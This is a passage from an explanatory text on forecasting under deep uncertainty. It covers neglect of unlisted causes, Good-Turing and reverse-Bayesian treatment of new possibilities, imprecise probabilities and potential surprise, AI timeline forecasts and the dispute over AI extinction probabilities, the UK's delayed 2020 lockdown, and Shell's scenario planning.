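The formula works for an event that somebody has named. Naming the event by its consequences helps, because "parts of the city lose power" includes blackouts from causes nobody has thought of. But if the forecaster lists causes one by one, she must also decide how much probability to give to the causes she hasn't listed, and experiments suggest that she will give them too little.

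Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to imagine 100 delays caused by a car that wouldn't start and divide them among the headings of a fault tree. Engineers use these diagrams to break a failure down into its possible causes. The full tree showed six main causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh heading, "All Other Problems". Other groups saw a tree with three of the main causes removed. The instructions warned everyone that the list was probably incomplete.

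With the full tree, students gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". If people had noticed what was missing when the researchers removed the first three, they would have moved those shares to "other", raising it to 46.8%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, along with those for professional mechanics who had an average of about 15 years' experience.

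| Who saw the shorter tree | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting, ignition and mischief missing) | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students (battery, fuel and engine missing) | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics (starting, ignition and mischief missing) | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the missing causes' share to the causes still listed. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Leaving causes off a list can therefore make the overall risk look smaller.

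The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved about a sixth, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. A later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors of this kind, though they still didn't correct for everything that was missing. So expertise helps, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that her experience has eliminated the error.

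Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. Missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under and, for example, count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew up the list to have included everything important. Such trust is a particular danger when a specialist gives a manager a neat list of risks.

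The 1978 study also found that people gave a cause more weight when the researchers split it into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later made this the centre of a general theory of how people judge probability, published in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and not the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

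judged P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Unpacking" a description into separate parts usually increases its total support. Suppose the grid forecaster's listed causes of a power shortage have a support of 95 and "anything else" has 5, so she gives the residual a probability of 5%. A colleague then asks her to replace "anything else" with "a software fault, sabotage, or anything else". If she judges their support to be 4, 3 and 4, the residual's support rises to 11 and its probability to about 10%, even though she has learned nothing new about the grid.

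To avoid neglecting "anything else", a forecaster can therefore unpack it, spending ten minutes listing what it might include before she gives it a probability. But too much unpacking can mislead her, as when Hickman's long list of ways Xi Jinping could lose office made his departure seem far too likely. To guard against this, the forecaster can unpack the expected outcome in as much detail as the surprises and check that the probabilities still add up to 100%.

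### Estimating the residual from past surprises

A forecaster with a record of past surprises can use it to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of surprises in the record. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

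Suppose the grid company has recorded 40 surprises. Some kinds, such as storm damage to power lines, have occurred many times, but 10 kinds have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a kind the company has not recorded is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

This works because 10 of the 40 surprises in the record were the only ones of their kind, so each of those 10 would have looked new to a forecaster who had seen only the other 39. If the next surprise comes from the same source as the others, it has about the same chance of being new, 10 in 40.

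The method assumes that each surprise is an independent draw from an unchanging mixture of kinds. Home batteries changed the mixture, so a record from before anyone owned one would be of little use for estimating the surprises they cause. The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its surprises. If it files every software fault under one heading, few kinds will have occurred only once and the estimate will be low, but if it separates faults by manufacturer and version, nearly every surprise will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The company should settle the headings before it counts. With only 10 one-off kinds, the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

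The 25% is the chance that a surprise, if one occurs, will be of a new kind. If one winter in five brings a surprise, the chance that a given winter brings a new kind is about 5%.

The method doesn't measure severity, because it counts a burst water main and a citywide blackout as one surprise each. A company with a 5% residual still has to decide what to do about it, and that decision depends on what the unknown events would be like.

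Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, offers a way to make that decision. He adds "something unforeseen" to the list of events and gives it a probability like any other. Because an unforeseen event may resemble a foreseen one in the ways that matter, he rejects the common assumption that every plan would do equally well if it happened, which lets analysts ignore it when choosing between plans. He ranks the characteristics of events by how much they affect the outcome of a decision, then matches the unforeseen event with the foreseen events that share as many of the top characteristics as possible. If several events match, he averages how well the plan would do in each.

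Forecasters can do this by raising the probability of foreseen events to stand in for similar ones nobody has thought of. Suppose the grid forecaster sets aside 5% for unforeseen events and reduces the chance of a severe freeze from 2% to 1.9% to make room. If she expects the unforeseen events to cause a power shortage, as a freeze would, she should choose her reserves as if a freeze had a 6.9% chance. That makes reserve stations worth much more.

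The battery surge shows how this can go wrong. Like a freeze, it caused a shortage, but it came too suddenly for her reserve stations to help. She would have needed to treat warning time as one of the most important characteristics. Bordley's method also needs a probability for the unforeseen event, which Shackle denied anyone could know.

### How the AI Futures Project adjusts its own model

AI forecasters rely more on judgement because they have such a short record to count from. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, publishes both its model's output and its members' own forecasts, so readers can see how the two differ.

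The version of the model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks the system can complete at a given success rate. The project extends the trend in time horizons to the level it thinks an "Automated Coder" would need, meaning an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. It then allows for slower growth in computing power, for AI speeding up AI research, and for each doubling of the time horizon being easier than the last. Because many of the inputs are guesses, the project runs the model many times with different values.

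Two of the project's members adjusted the December 2025 results in different ways. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median arrival date of late 2030, but he set his own median at mid 2032, mainly because of mistakes in the model that he could not identify and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of arrival from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost everything, would still not exist in 2050.

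The project could add the known shortage of data to its model, so only Lifland's allowance for unidentified mistakes is a true residual. He had made a similar allowance before. The project's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", while he said 2030. By December 2025 he thought his own date looked better.

The project's account of what was wrong with the earlier model supports him. The newer model put the same milestone up to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. About two of those years came from how the earlier model handled AI's contribution to research. Its designers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find, and a bug made the contribution of early AI systems too large. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the assumption was a failure of the model and the bug was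 an error of calculation.

Outside critics had found fault with the earlier model too. One, who writes as titotal, examined its code and objected that the model had very little empirical support, particularly for its assumption that progress would be faster than exponential. The project agreed that more evidence would be welcome, but said it could not get evidence for every factor it thought important.

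That assumption still has a large effect on the newer model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the newer model's 33 inputs, the one that controls whether doublings get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland's allowance of about a year and a half looks small next to that 21-year difference. His wide range expresses more of his doubt than the change in his median does.

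Since then the forecasts have moved the other way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the project added further ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method, so an error in METR's time horizons now affects the forecasts less. But all the methods feed into the same model, so a mistake elsewhere in that model would affect the forecasts however the methods are weighted. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. By November, the project had titled a further update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence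 explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

None of these milestones has settled the matter, but Lifland's two adjustments show how hard it is to guess the direction of an unknown mistake. Moving to a later date looked right for the earlier model but, within months, looked doubtful for the newer one. Kokotajlo's wider range allowed for an error in either direction but gave less guidance to anyone who needed a date. The August forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. A planner who thinks governments or companies might slow down on purpose has to estimate separately how likely that is and how much delay it would cause.

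## Withholding judgement, and how it differs from an even chance

A forecaster who corrects for model failure still ends up with a single number, but sometimes she has so little evidence that she would rather not give one. Suppose the grid company wants to know whether the government will decide before next winter to make battery owners stagger their charging, which would prevent another night-time surge. The grid forecaster has no past cases to count, and the ministry has said nothing. She answers that she doesn't know, and a colleague enters 50% in the company's spreadsheet. He means to record her ignorance, but 50% is a forecast that the government is as likely to act as not, and she never made that forecast.

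### Why 50% is not neutral

A probability commits the person who holds it to certain bets. If she puts the chance that the government passes the rule at 50%, a ticket that pays £100 if it passes is worth £50 to her on average, so she should be willing to buy it for £45. She should also be willing to pay £45 for a ticket that pays £100 if there is no rule. Someone who has no idea whether the rule will pass might sensibly turn down both offers, especially if the seller might have inside information from the ministry.

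The company makes the same kind of bet when it buys equipment. Suppose a fast-starting reserve would save it £10 million if there is no rule and nothing otherwise. With a 50% chance of no rule, the expected saving is £5 million, so the company should buy the reserve at £4 million and refuse it at £6 million. These choices depend on the colleague's 50%, although nobody had any evidence for that figure.

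Several guesses of 50% can together imply great confidence. If a forecaster enters 50% for each of ten unrelated questions, he implies a chance of more than 99.9% that at least one of the ten events will happen.

The number also depends on how he divides up the possibilities. If he lists two, a compulsory rule and no compulsory rule, equal shares give each 50%. If he splits the second into a voluntary scheme and no action, each of the three gets a third. The chance of a compulsory rule falls from 50% to 33%, although he has learned nothing about the government's plans. If a voluntary scheme wouldn't prevent a surge, the expected saving from the reserve rises to £6.7 million, and the company should now buy it at £6 million.

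A forecaster who follows what philosophers call the principle of indifference gives equal probability to options she has no reason to choose between. This works for a die, because its six similar faces justify a list of six options, but many questions have no such list. Suppose she knows only that a battery takes between one and three hours to charge. If she treats all times in that range as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it takes less than two hours. But she could equally well consider the charging speed, which lies between a third of a charge and one full charge per hour. If she treats all speeds in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two hours is 75%.

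A 50% forecast can still be a good one when there is evidence for it. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the forecaster has good reason to give heads 50%, and one more toss would barely change that forecast. But one phone call from the ministry could move her forecast for the charging rule to 95%.

### Giving a range

She can record that difference with an imprecise probability. She might put the chance of a compulsory rule at 20% to 70% and keep the coin at 50%. We can read the range as a pair of prices. She would buy the ticket on the rule for up to £20, sell such a ticket for £70 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

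The probability range of 20% to 70% differs in meaning from the ranges forecasters use to measure their surprise rate. A range of 9,600 to 10,400 megawatts is wrong if the peak falls outside it. But whether or not the government passes the rule, the result can't show that 20% to 70% was wrong.

The company can still use the range for some decisions. If the chance of a rule is 20% to 70%, the chance of no rule is 30% to 80%, and the reserve's expected saving is £3 million to £8 million. The reserve is therefore worth buying at £2 million but not at £9 million. If the price is between £3 million and £8 million, the company needs a way to decide that doesn't depend on a single probability.

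One can imagine the range as a panel of advisers who each hold an exact probability and all update on the same evidence. Suppose someone leaks a draft regulation, and such a leak is nine times as likely if the government is planning a rule as if it isn't. Each adviser multiplies her odds by nine. The most doubtful adviser began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and is now at 9 to 4, or 69%. The most confident moves from 70% to 95%. The range has narrowed from 50 percentage points to 26.

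But a forecaster who wants to rule nothing out might start with a range of 0% to 100%, and then the range never narrows. An adviser who began at about one in 900 is still at only 1% after the leak, and others began lower still. A hundred more leaks would not help, because some adviser will always have started low enough to remain near 0%. To learn anything, the forecaster has to dismiss the most extreme advisers at the start, and she has no clear rule for how many to dismiss. Still, she may find it easier to judge that the chance is above 5% than that it is exactly 43%.

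The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem, about bets offered one after another. Suppose someone offers her the ticket on the rule for £45. She declines, because her limit is £20. An hour later he offers her the opposite ticket for £45, and she declines again, because her limit for that one is £30. Together the tickets would have cost £90 and paid £100 whatever the government did. By declining both, she missed a certain profit of £10, which she could have made if she had known both offers were coming.

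### Shackle's potential surprise

Shackle wanted to avoid probabilities altogether. His measure is how surprised the forecaster would be if something happened while she still saw the world as she does now. Derbyshire suggests a scale from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to 10, for one that seems impossible. The forecaster rates each outcome by the obstacles in its way. The grid forecaster sees no obstacle to the government passing a rule, setting up a voluntary scheme or doing nothing, so she rates all three 0. A total ban on home batteries would meet fierce opposition, so she rates it 8.

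A colleague then points out that the manufacturer could itself stagger the charging with another software update. She gives this a surprise rating of 1. If she were using probabilities, she would have to take the new outcome's share from something else. Surprise ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so she changes the others only if the new idea gives her a reason to. She might decide, for instance, that the government is less likely to act if the manufacturer does.

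Derbyshire's main argument for potential surprise concerns the residual, which covers the possibilities not on an analyst's list. An analyst who works with probabilities will probably set aside too little for it. When new possibilities emerge, she then has to lower the probabilities of the events already on her list. She may lower a dangerous event's probability so far that policymakers stop paying attention to it. With potential surprise, she can give the residual a surprise rating of 0 without changing any other rating.

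To decide, she looks for the most striking good and bad outcomes of each option, considering both their size and how surprising they would be. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur is considering a $5,000 investment. The most striking loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the most striking gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. She finds a similar pair for each of her other options, then chooses the pair with the trade-off she likes best.

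The main drawback of potential surprise is that it gives no expected values. To calculate one, a forecaster would multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results, but surprise ratings, unlike probabilities, don't sum to a fixed total. Suppose two investments have the same striking loss and gain, but one usually makes a little money and the other usually loses a little. Shackle's method treats them as equally good. Nor could an insurer with 10,000 customers use it to set premiums, because they depend on the average claim.

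Derbyshire replies that an expected value is an average over endless repetitions, while a government faces one particular pandemic and cares how many people die in it. Shackle focused on what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances so much that nobody can make the same choice again. The fact that a decision can't be repeated is a good reason to look beyond the average, but an entrepreneur who will invest only once still needs to know whether she is much more likely to lose than to gain.

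There is some evidence that asking people about surprise helps them imagine more extreme outcomes. Derbyshire reports a randomised trial in which people gave more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable". He acknowledges that the trial did not test the theory directly.

Potential surprise also fails to distinguish a known even chance from ignorance:

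| | Fair coin | Charging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 50% heads | 50% (the colleague's entry) |
| Imprecise probability | 50% heads | 20% to 70% |
| Potential surprise | 0 for heads, 0 for tails | 0 for a rule, 0 for no rule |

The zeros for the charging rule express withheld judgement well, because they favour neither answer. But the coin gets the same zeros, even though the forecaster knows far more about it. Zeros are also hard to check against events, because whatever the government does, she can say she thought it perfectly possible.

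### When a new possibility comes to light

A forecaster who sticks to probabilities needs a way to revise them when she discovers a possibility she had not listed. When the woman with the urn drew a yellow ball, she could not use Bayes' rule to do this. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a principle for such cases, known as "reverse Bayesianism". The forecaster assigns some probability to the new possibility and reduces the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so the ratios among the old ones stay the same.

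Suppose that on the night of the surge, the grid forecaster considers two explanations for the record reading. She gives 0.6 to faulty meters (A) and 0.4 to an unannounced night shift at a large factory (B). Then a colleague suggests home batteries (C), and she thinks this deserves 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the other two:

- A: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- C: 0.2

A is still one and a half times as likely as B. The principle doesn't determine how much probability she should give C. It can also have awkward effects. If the company sends engineers to check any cause with a probability above 50%, it will no longer send them to check the meters, although nobody has found evidence that the meters work.

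The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that the discovery may favour one of the old possibilities over another. Perhaps the forecaster thought faulty meters more likely because she believed no real demand could rise so much in one minute. She has now learned from the batteries that software can switch on thousands of machines at once, and factories use such software too. She no longer has that reason to favour A over B, so she should probably give each 0.4. Under Karni and Vierø's principle she would still favour A.

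A defender of the principle could split the change into two steps. The forecaster first gives C some probability while keeping the old ratio, then learns a fact about software and updates on it in the ordinary way. This saves the principle, but she still has to notice that she learned something from the discovery. So before she scales down her old probabilities, she should ask why she favoured one possibility over the other.

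A record of past surprises can help with the share for new possibilities. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines a family of formulas that statisticians developed for problems such as the discovery of new species:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind = (α × kinds seen so far + θ) / (surprises seen so far + θ)

The number θ reflects how much novelty the forecaster expected at the start, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly past novelty makes her expect more. Suppose the grid company's 40 recorded surprises were of 16 kinds. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 9 in 41, or about 22%. If α is 0 and θ is still 1, the number of kinds doesn't matter and the chance is 1 in 41, or about 2%.

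For a kind that has already occurred, the chance is the number of times it has occurred minus α, divided by the same total as before. With α at 0.5, if storms caused 12 surprises and transformer fires caused 4, their chances are in the ratio 11.5 to 3.5. A surprise of a new kind lowers both chances slightly but doesn't change their ratio, as Karni and Vierø's principle requires. Schipper proves that this family of formulas always obeys the principle. He also shows that a wider class of beliefs, in which the pattern of repeats matters but their order doesn't, need not obey it. So even in this simple setting, a forecaster can reasonably reject the principle. Schipper also shows how to infer α and θ from the bets someone is willing to make, but this doesn't establish which values are right for electricity grids.

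### The dispute over numbers for AI catastrophe

People disagree about whether forecasters should give any probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept such forecasts as an academic exercise but oppose using them to set government policy. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that nobody can justify these probabilities. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, as insurers count car accidents. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously.

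Their main evidence is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for identifying superforecasters, helped to organise. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the graph.

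Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record would not show whose estimate to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for a standard score to show reliably that the first was better.

This overstates the difficulty a little, because the calculation compares average scores over all kinds of events. Someone who looked only at the second forecaster's 1% forecasts could detect her error much sooner. She would expect about ten of a thousand such events to happen, but if each had a one-in-a-million chance, probably none would. The conclusion still holds for extinction, because nobody can collect a thousand forecasts of it and wait for the results.

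Tetlock favours numerical forecasts because verbal ones are vaguer. At a conference in June 2026, reported by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he said that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Two officials can agree on the phrase without noticing that they disagree about the risk. He also thinks prominent experts have little reason to be clearer, because in an open contest "the best they can do is tie". He was talking about forecasting in general. His point about scoring is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts, but his point about hidden disagreement still applies fully.

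One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports him. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that numbers are a poor way to signal concern, because people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had given no number, nobody would have known how far her view was from theirs.

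They also suggest that governments, if they must listen to anyone, should prefer forecasting experts to AI experts. But the superforecasters did worse on the tournament's AI benchmark questions. This weakens the case for trusting general forecasting skill on this subject, though it doesn't show that the AI experts were right about extinction.

A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why such policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, since restrictions limit people's freedom. That is a political judgement about who should bear the harm from a mistake,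 and a better forecast would not settle it.

A range can at least show where the disagreement matters. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at £100 trillion and a safety measure would remove one-hundredth of the risk. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the measure is worth £3.8 billion. At the experts' 3%, it is worth £30 billion. Both groups should accept the measure if it costs less than £3.8 billion and reject it if it costs more than £30 billion, so the government has to choose between their forecasts only if the cost falls between those figures. Someone whose estimate is almost zero would reject the measure even at £1 billion. Anyone who regards extinction as an unlimited loss would accept it at any price, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God.

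### How withheld judgement turned into waiting

A government that withholds judgement still has some policy in place, and that policy has effects while the government waits. When COVID-19 reached the UK, officials did not know how far or how fast it was spreading. The public inquiry into the pandemic published its findings on the main decisions in November 2025, and its chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*. By 12 March the attempt to contain the virus had failed, but according to Pym, the BBC's health editor, the inquiry found that scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they were unaware how widely the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic, which the inquiry called the wrong approach.

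The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett said the evidence suggested that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000.

According to the report's summary, modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator that this word overstated the certainty of a model. He had also checked with Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist whose evidence the inquiry had used. In Ferguson's scenario, both the voluntary restrictions and the lockdown came a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for starting the whole response a week earlier, and moving the lockdown alone might have saved fewer lives.

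In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He said the body of the report had used more careful language, and that the academic paper behind the figure had not made the point about voluntary restrictions clear. The inquiry kept its broader finding, that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because that finding rested on all the evidence and not only on one model. The regulator had not questioned it.

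Derbyshire infers too much from the 23,000 figure. He reasons that because a virus spreads exponentially, a two-week delay may have led to the loss of "many more than 50,000 lives". But if 23,000 deaths were 48% of the total, England had about 48,000 deaths in the whole first wave, and a delay can't have caused more deaths than that. If acting a second week earlier had cut the remaining deaths by another 48%, acting two weeks earlier would have saved about 35,000 lives, though this is a rough estimate based on a disputed figure.

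He also suggests that Shackle's method might have led to an immediate quarantine, because it directs attention to the worst case. Hallett's account gives some reason for doubt. All four governments of the UK knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would be infected, with a very large loss of life, yet they made no plans for a lockdown or for how to end one. Hallett blames this partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

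Governments had reasons to wait before imposing lockdowns, which interrupted children's education, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and harmed people's mental health. Hallett says governments should avoid them if they can. A delay makes sense when better information will arrive while they can still choose, but in an epidemic they soon lose that choice.

Starting the voluntary restrictions earlier, when there were fewer cases, would have been a better way to learn than waiting. Hallett argues that there would then have been time to see whether they worked. The lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary.

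But uncertainty doesn't explain all the delay. By autumn 2020, scientists understood the virus much better, testing had expanded, and a second wave had been forecast for months. The UK government still did not impose a short lockdown in late September or early October, and England locked down again on 5 November. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures when outbreaks appeared. Its cases grew more slowly, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

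## Scenario planning: how it is done and what it changes

In early 2020 the UK's four governments had an estimate of how many people a pandemic might infect in a bad case, but no plan for a lockdown if that case arose. Scenario planners try to close this kind of gap. They describe a possible future, without claiming that it will happen, in enough detail for a minister or manager to ask how her present plans would fare in it and what she would wish she had done beforehand.

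### From a decision to a set of futures

Suppose a government department must decide by next spring whether to sign a seven-year contract with an AI company to assess applications for disability benefit. The department has 6,000 caseworkers and expects to keep only 1,500 if it signs.

Its planners begin with the decision because how far ahead to look and what to leave out depend on it. They can leave out drone warfare and factory robots, for example, which are part of the future of AI but don't matter much to this contract. They then list the driving forces, the things that will determine whether the contract turns out well. These are the number of applicants, the accuracy of AI systems, the price, the number of companies able to do the work and the attitude of the courts.

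Next they separate what is settled from what is uncertain. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985), who ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, calls the settled part "predetermined elements". These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days after that. The department's equivalent is the age of the population. Disability is more common among older people, and everyone who will be 60 in seven years is already 53, so the planners can include a rise in applications in every scenario.

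The two uncertain forces that seem to matter most are whether AI becomes reliable enough to judge disputed claims and whether other companies could take over the work. Two possible answers to each question give four futures. The planners write a short narrative for each, with causes and a sequence of events. In one, the system handles disputed claims well by the third year, and the department lets its experienced caseworkers go. Two rival suppliers lose money and close. In the sixth year the remaining company doubles its price, knowing that the department can no longer process claims by hand. The narrative shows how the staff cuts led to the price rise, which a table of high and low prices would not show.

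Finally, they test the draft contract in each future.

| Future | What happens under the draft contract |
|---|---|
| Reliable AI, many suppliers | It works, but the department overpays once rivals cut their prices |
| Reliable AI, one supplier | It works until the supplier raises its price |
| Unreliable AI, many suppliers | Appeals pile up, and changing supplier doesn't help |
| Unreliable AI, one supplier | Appeals pile up, and there are too few caseworkers to hear them |

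The planners might now ask for a right to leave after three years, for records that a rival's system can read, and for 3,000 caseworkers to stay until the AI has handled disputed claims for two years. Each change helps in at least two of the futures. Keeping the extra caseworkers is expensive, though, and the department will not have needed them if the AI proves reliable from the start.

### Shell before the oil shock

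Herman Kahn made scenarios popular in the 1950s by writing accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked mainly for the military. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener started from a "surprise-free" projection, which continued the trends they expected, and then described departures from it. Kahn knew that several decades were very unlikely to pass without a surprise.

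Wack kept a surprise-free scenario in his sets, even though he thought such a future rarely came about. Managers shown only unfamiliar futures would feel threatened and reject the whole exercise, so he included one that they already expected.

Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French company, was much like the benefits department's. He combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and France's rules on oil imports, into four futures. They were little help, because each merely pointed to its own obvious strategy. Shell's head office had a similar problem in 1971 with four scenarios that differed in economic growth, taxes on oil and the use of other fuels. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but senior managers could see nothing to do about them. Wack came to call such sets "first-generation" scenarios.

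The next set of scenarios changed after Wack's team studied the people who would make the decisions. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within a few years, so it would do better to raise prices than to keep pumping more. Oil companies' plans assumed that Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but producing that much would earn the country more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. The team found no exporter with both plenty of oil and a pressing need for the income, so the countries able to meet the rapidly rising demand had no reason to do so.

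The benefits department's planners could improve their own set of scenarios in the same way, by asking what a sole supplier would want once the caseworkers have left. A higher price would then look almost inevitable, rather than like one possibility among several.

In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement between the producers and the companies was due for renegotiation. The second assumed that the world would have enough oil, to show managers what they had to believe if they expected business as usual. One scenario in this family, called "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to use up their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident at a time when nobody had spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30%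 chance of finding enough. If there were four such regions and their chances were independent, the chance of all four succeeding would be less than 1%.

Senior managers were impressed and extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and Shell warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But Wack estimated that over the following months no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on what they had heard.

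He concluded that he had to change how managers saw their business, so he made the 1973 scenarios more direct. All the main ones now included a steep rise in the oil price. The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that oil demand, which had always grown faster than the economy, would soon grow more slowly. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. During the war of October 1973, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and within months the oil price had roughly quadrupled.

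Wack says more about what the planners told managers than about what managers then built or cancelled. He reports that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently, and that this helped the company adjust faster. He also says Shell prepared for a deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected. Yet he admits that some managers weren't convinced until the embargo happened. Wack was an insider, and his account, published twelve years after the embargo, doesn't compare Shell's investments with those of its rivals.

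Some later accounts make larger claims. According to strategy+business, a management magazine, scenario planning warned Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the second price shock of 1979, the collapse of oil prices in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Harvard Business Review (2013) says only that the planners had envisioned the turmoil of the 1970s "to some extent", and that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a history of the method by a veteran futurist, traces much of its early reputation to Shell. Hundreds of companies went on to use scenarios, so one famous success doesn't show how often they work.

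Shell's planners had included an oil shock in their scenarios. By 1973 they had ruled out the futures without one, so in effect they had correctly forecast it. Their date was wrong by about two years, but they had allowed for that by simulating a shock before, during and after an economic downturn. Shell's experience is good evidence that a company can prepare for an event without knowing when it will come, but much weaker evidence that it can prepare for an event missing from every scenario.

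### What happens to people's judgement

By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, reported using scenario planning. More than thirty years later, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues could find only three experiments on whether the method changes managers' judgement, and all three used students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014).

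In the first, published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked business students to give ranges for quantities that mattered to a problem they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. This is probably an improvement, because people usually make their ranges too narrow. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they had thought about the question for longer.

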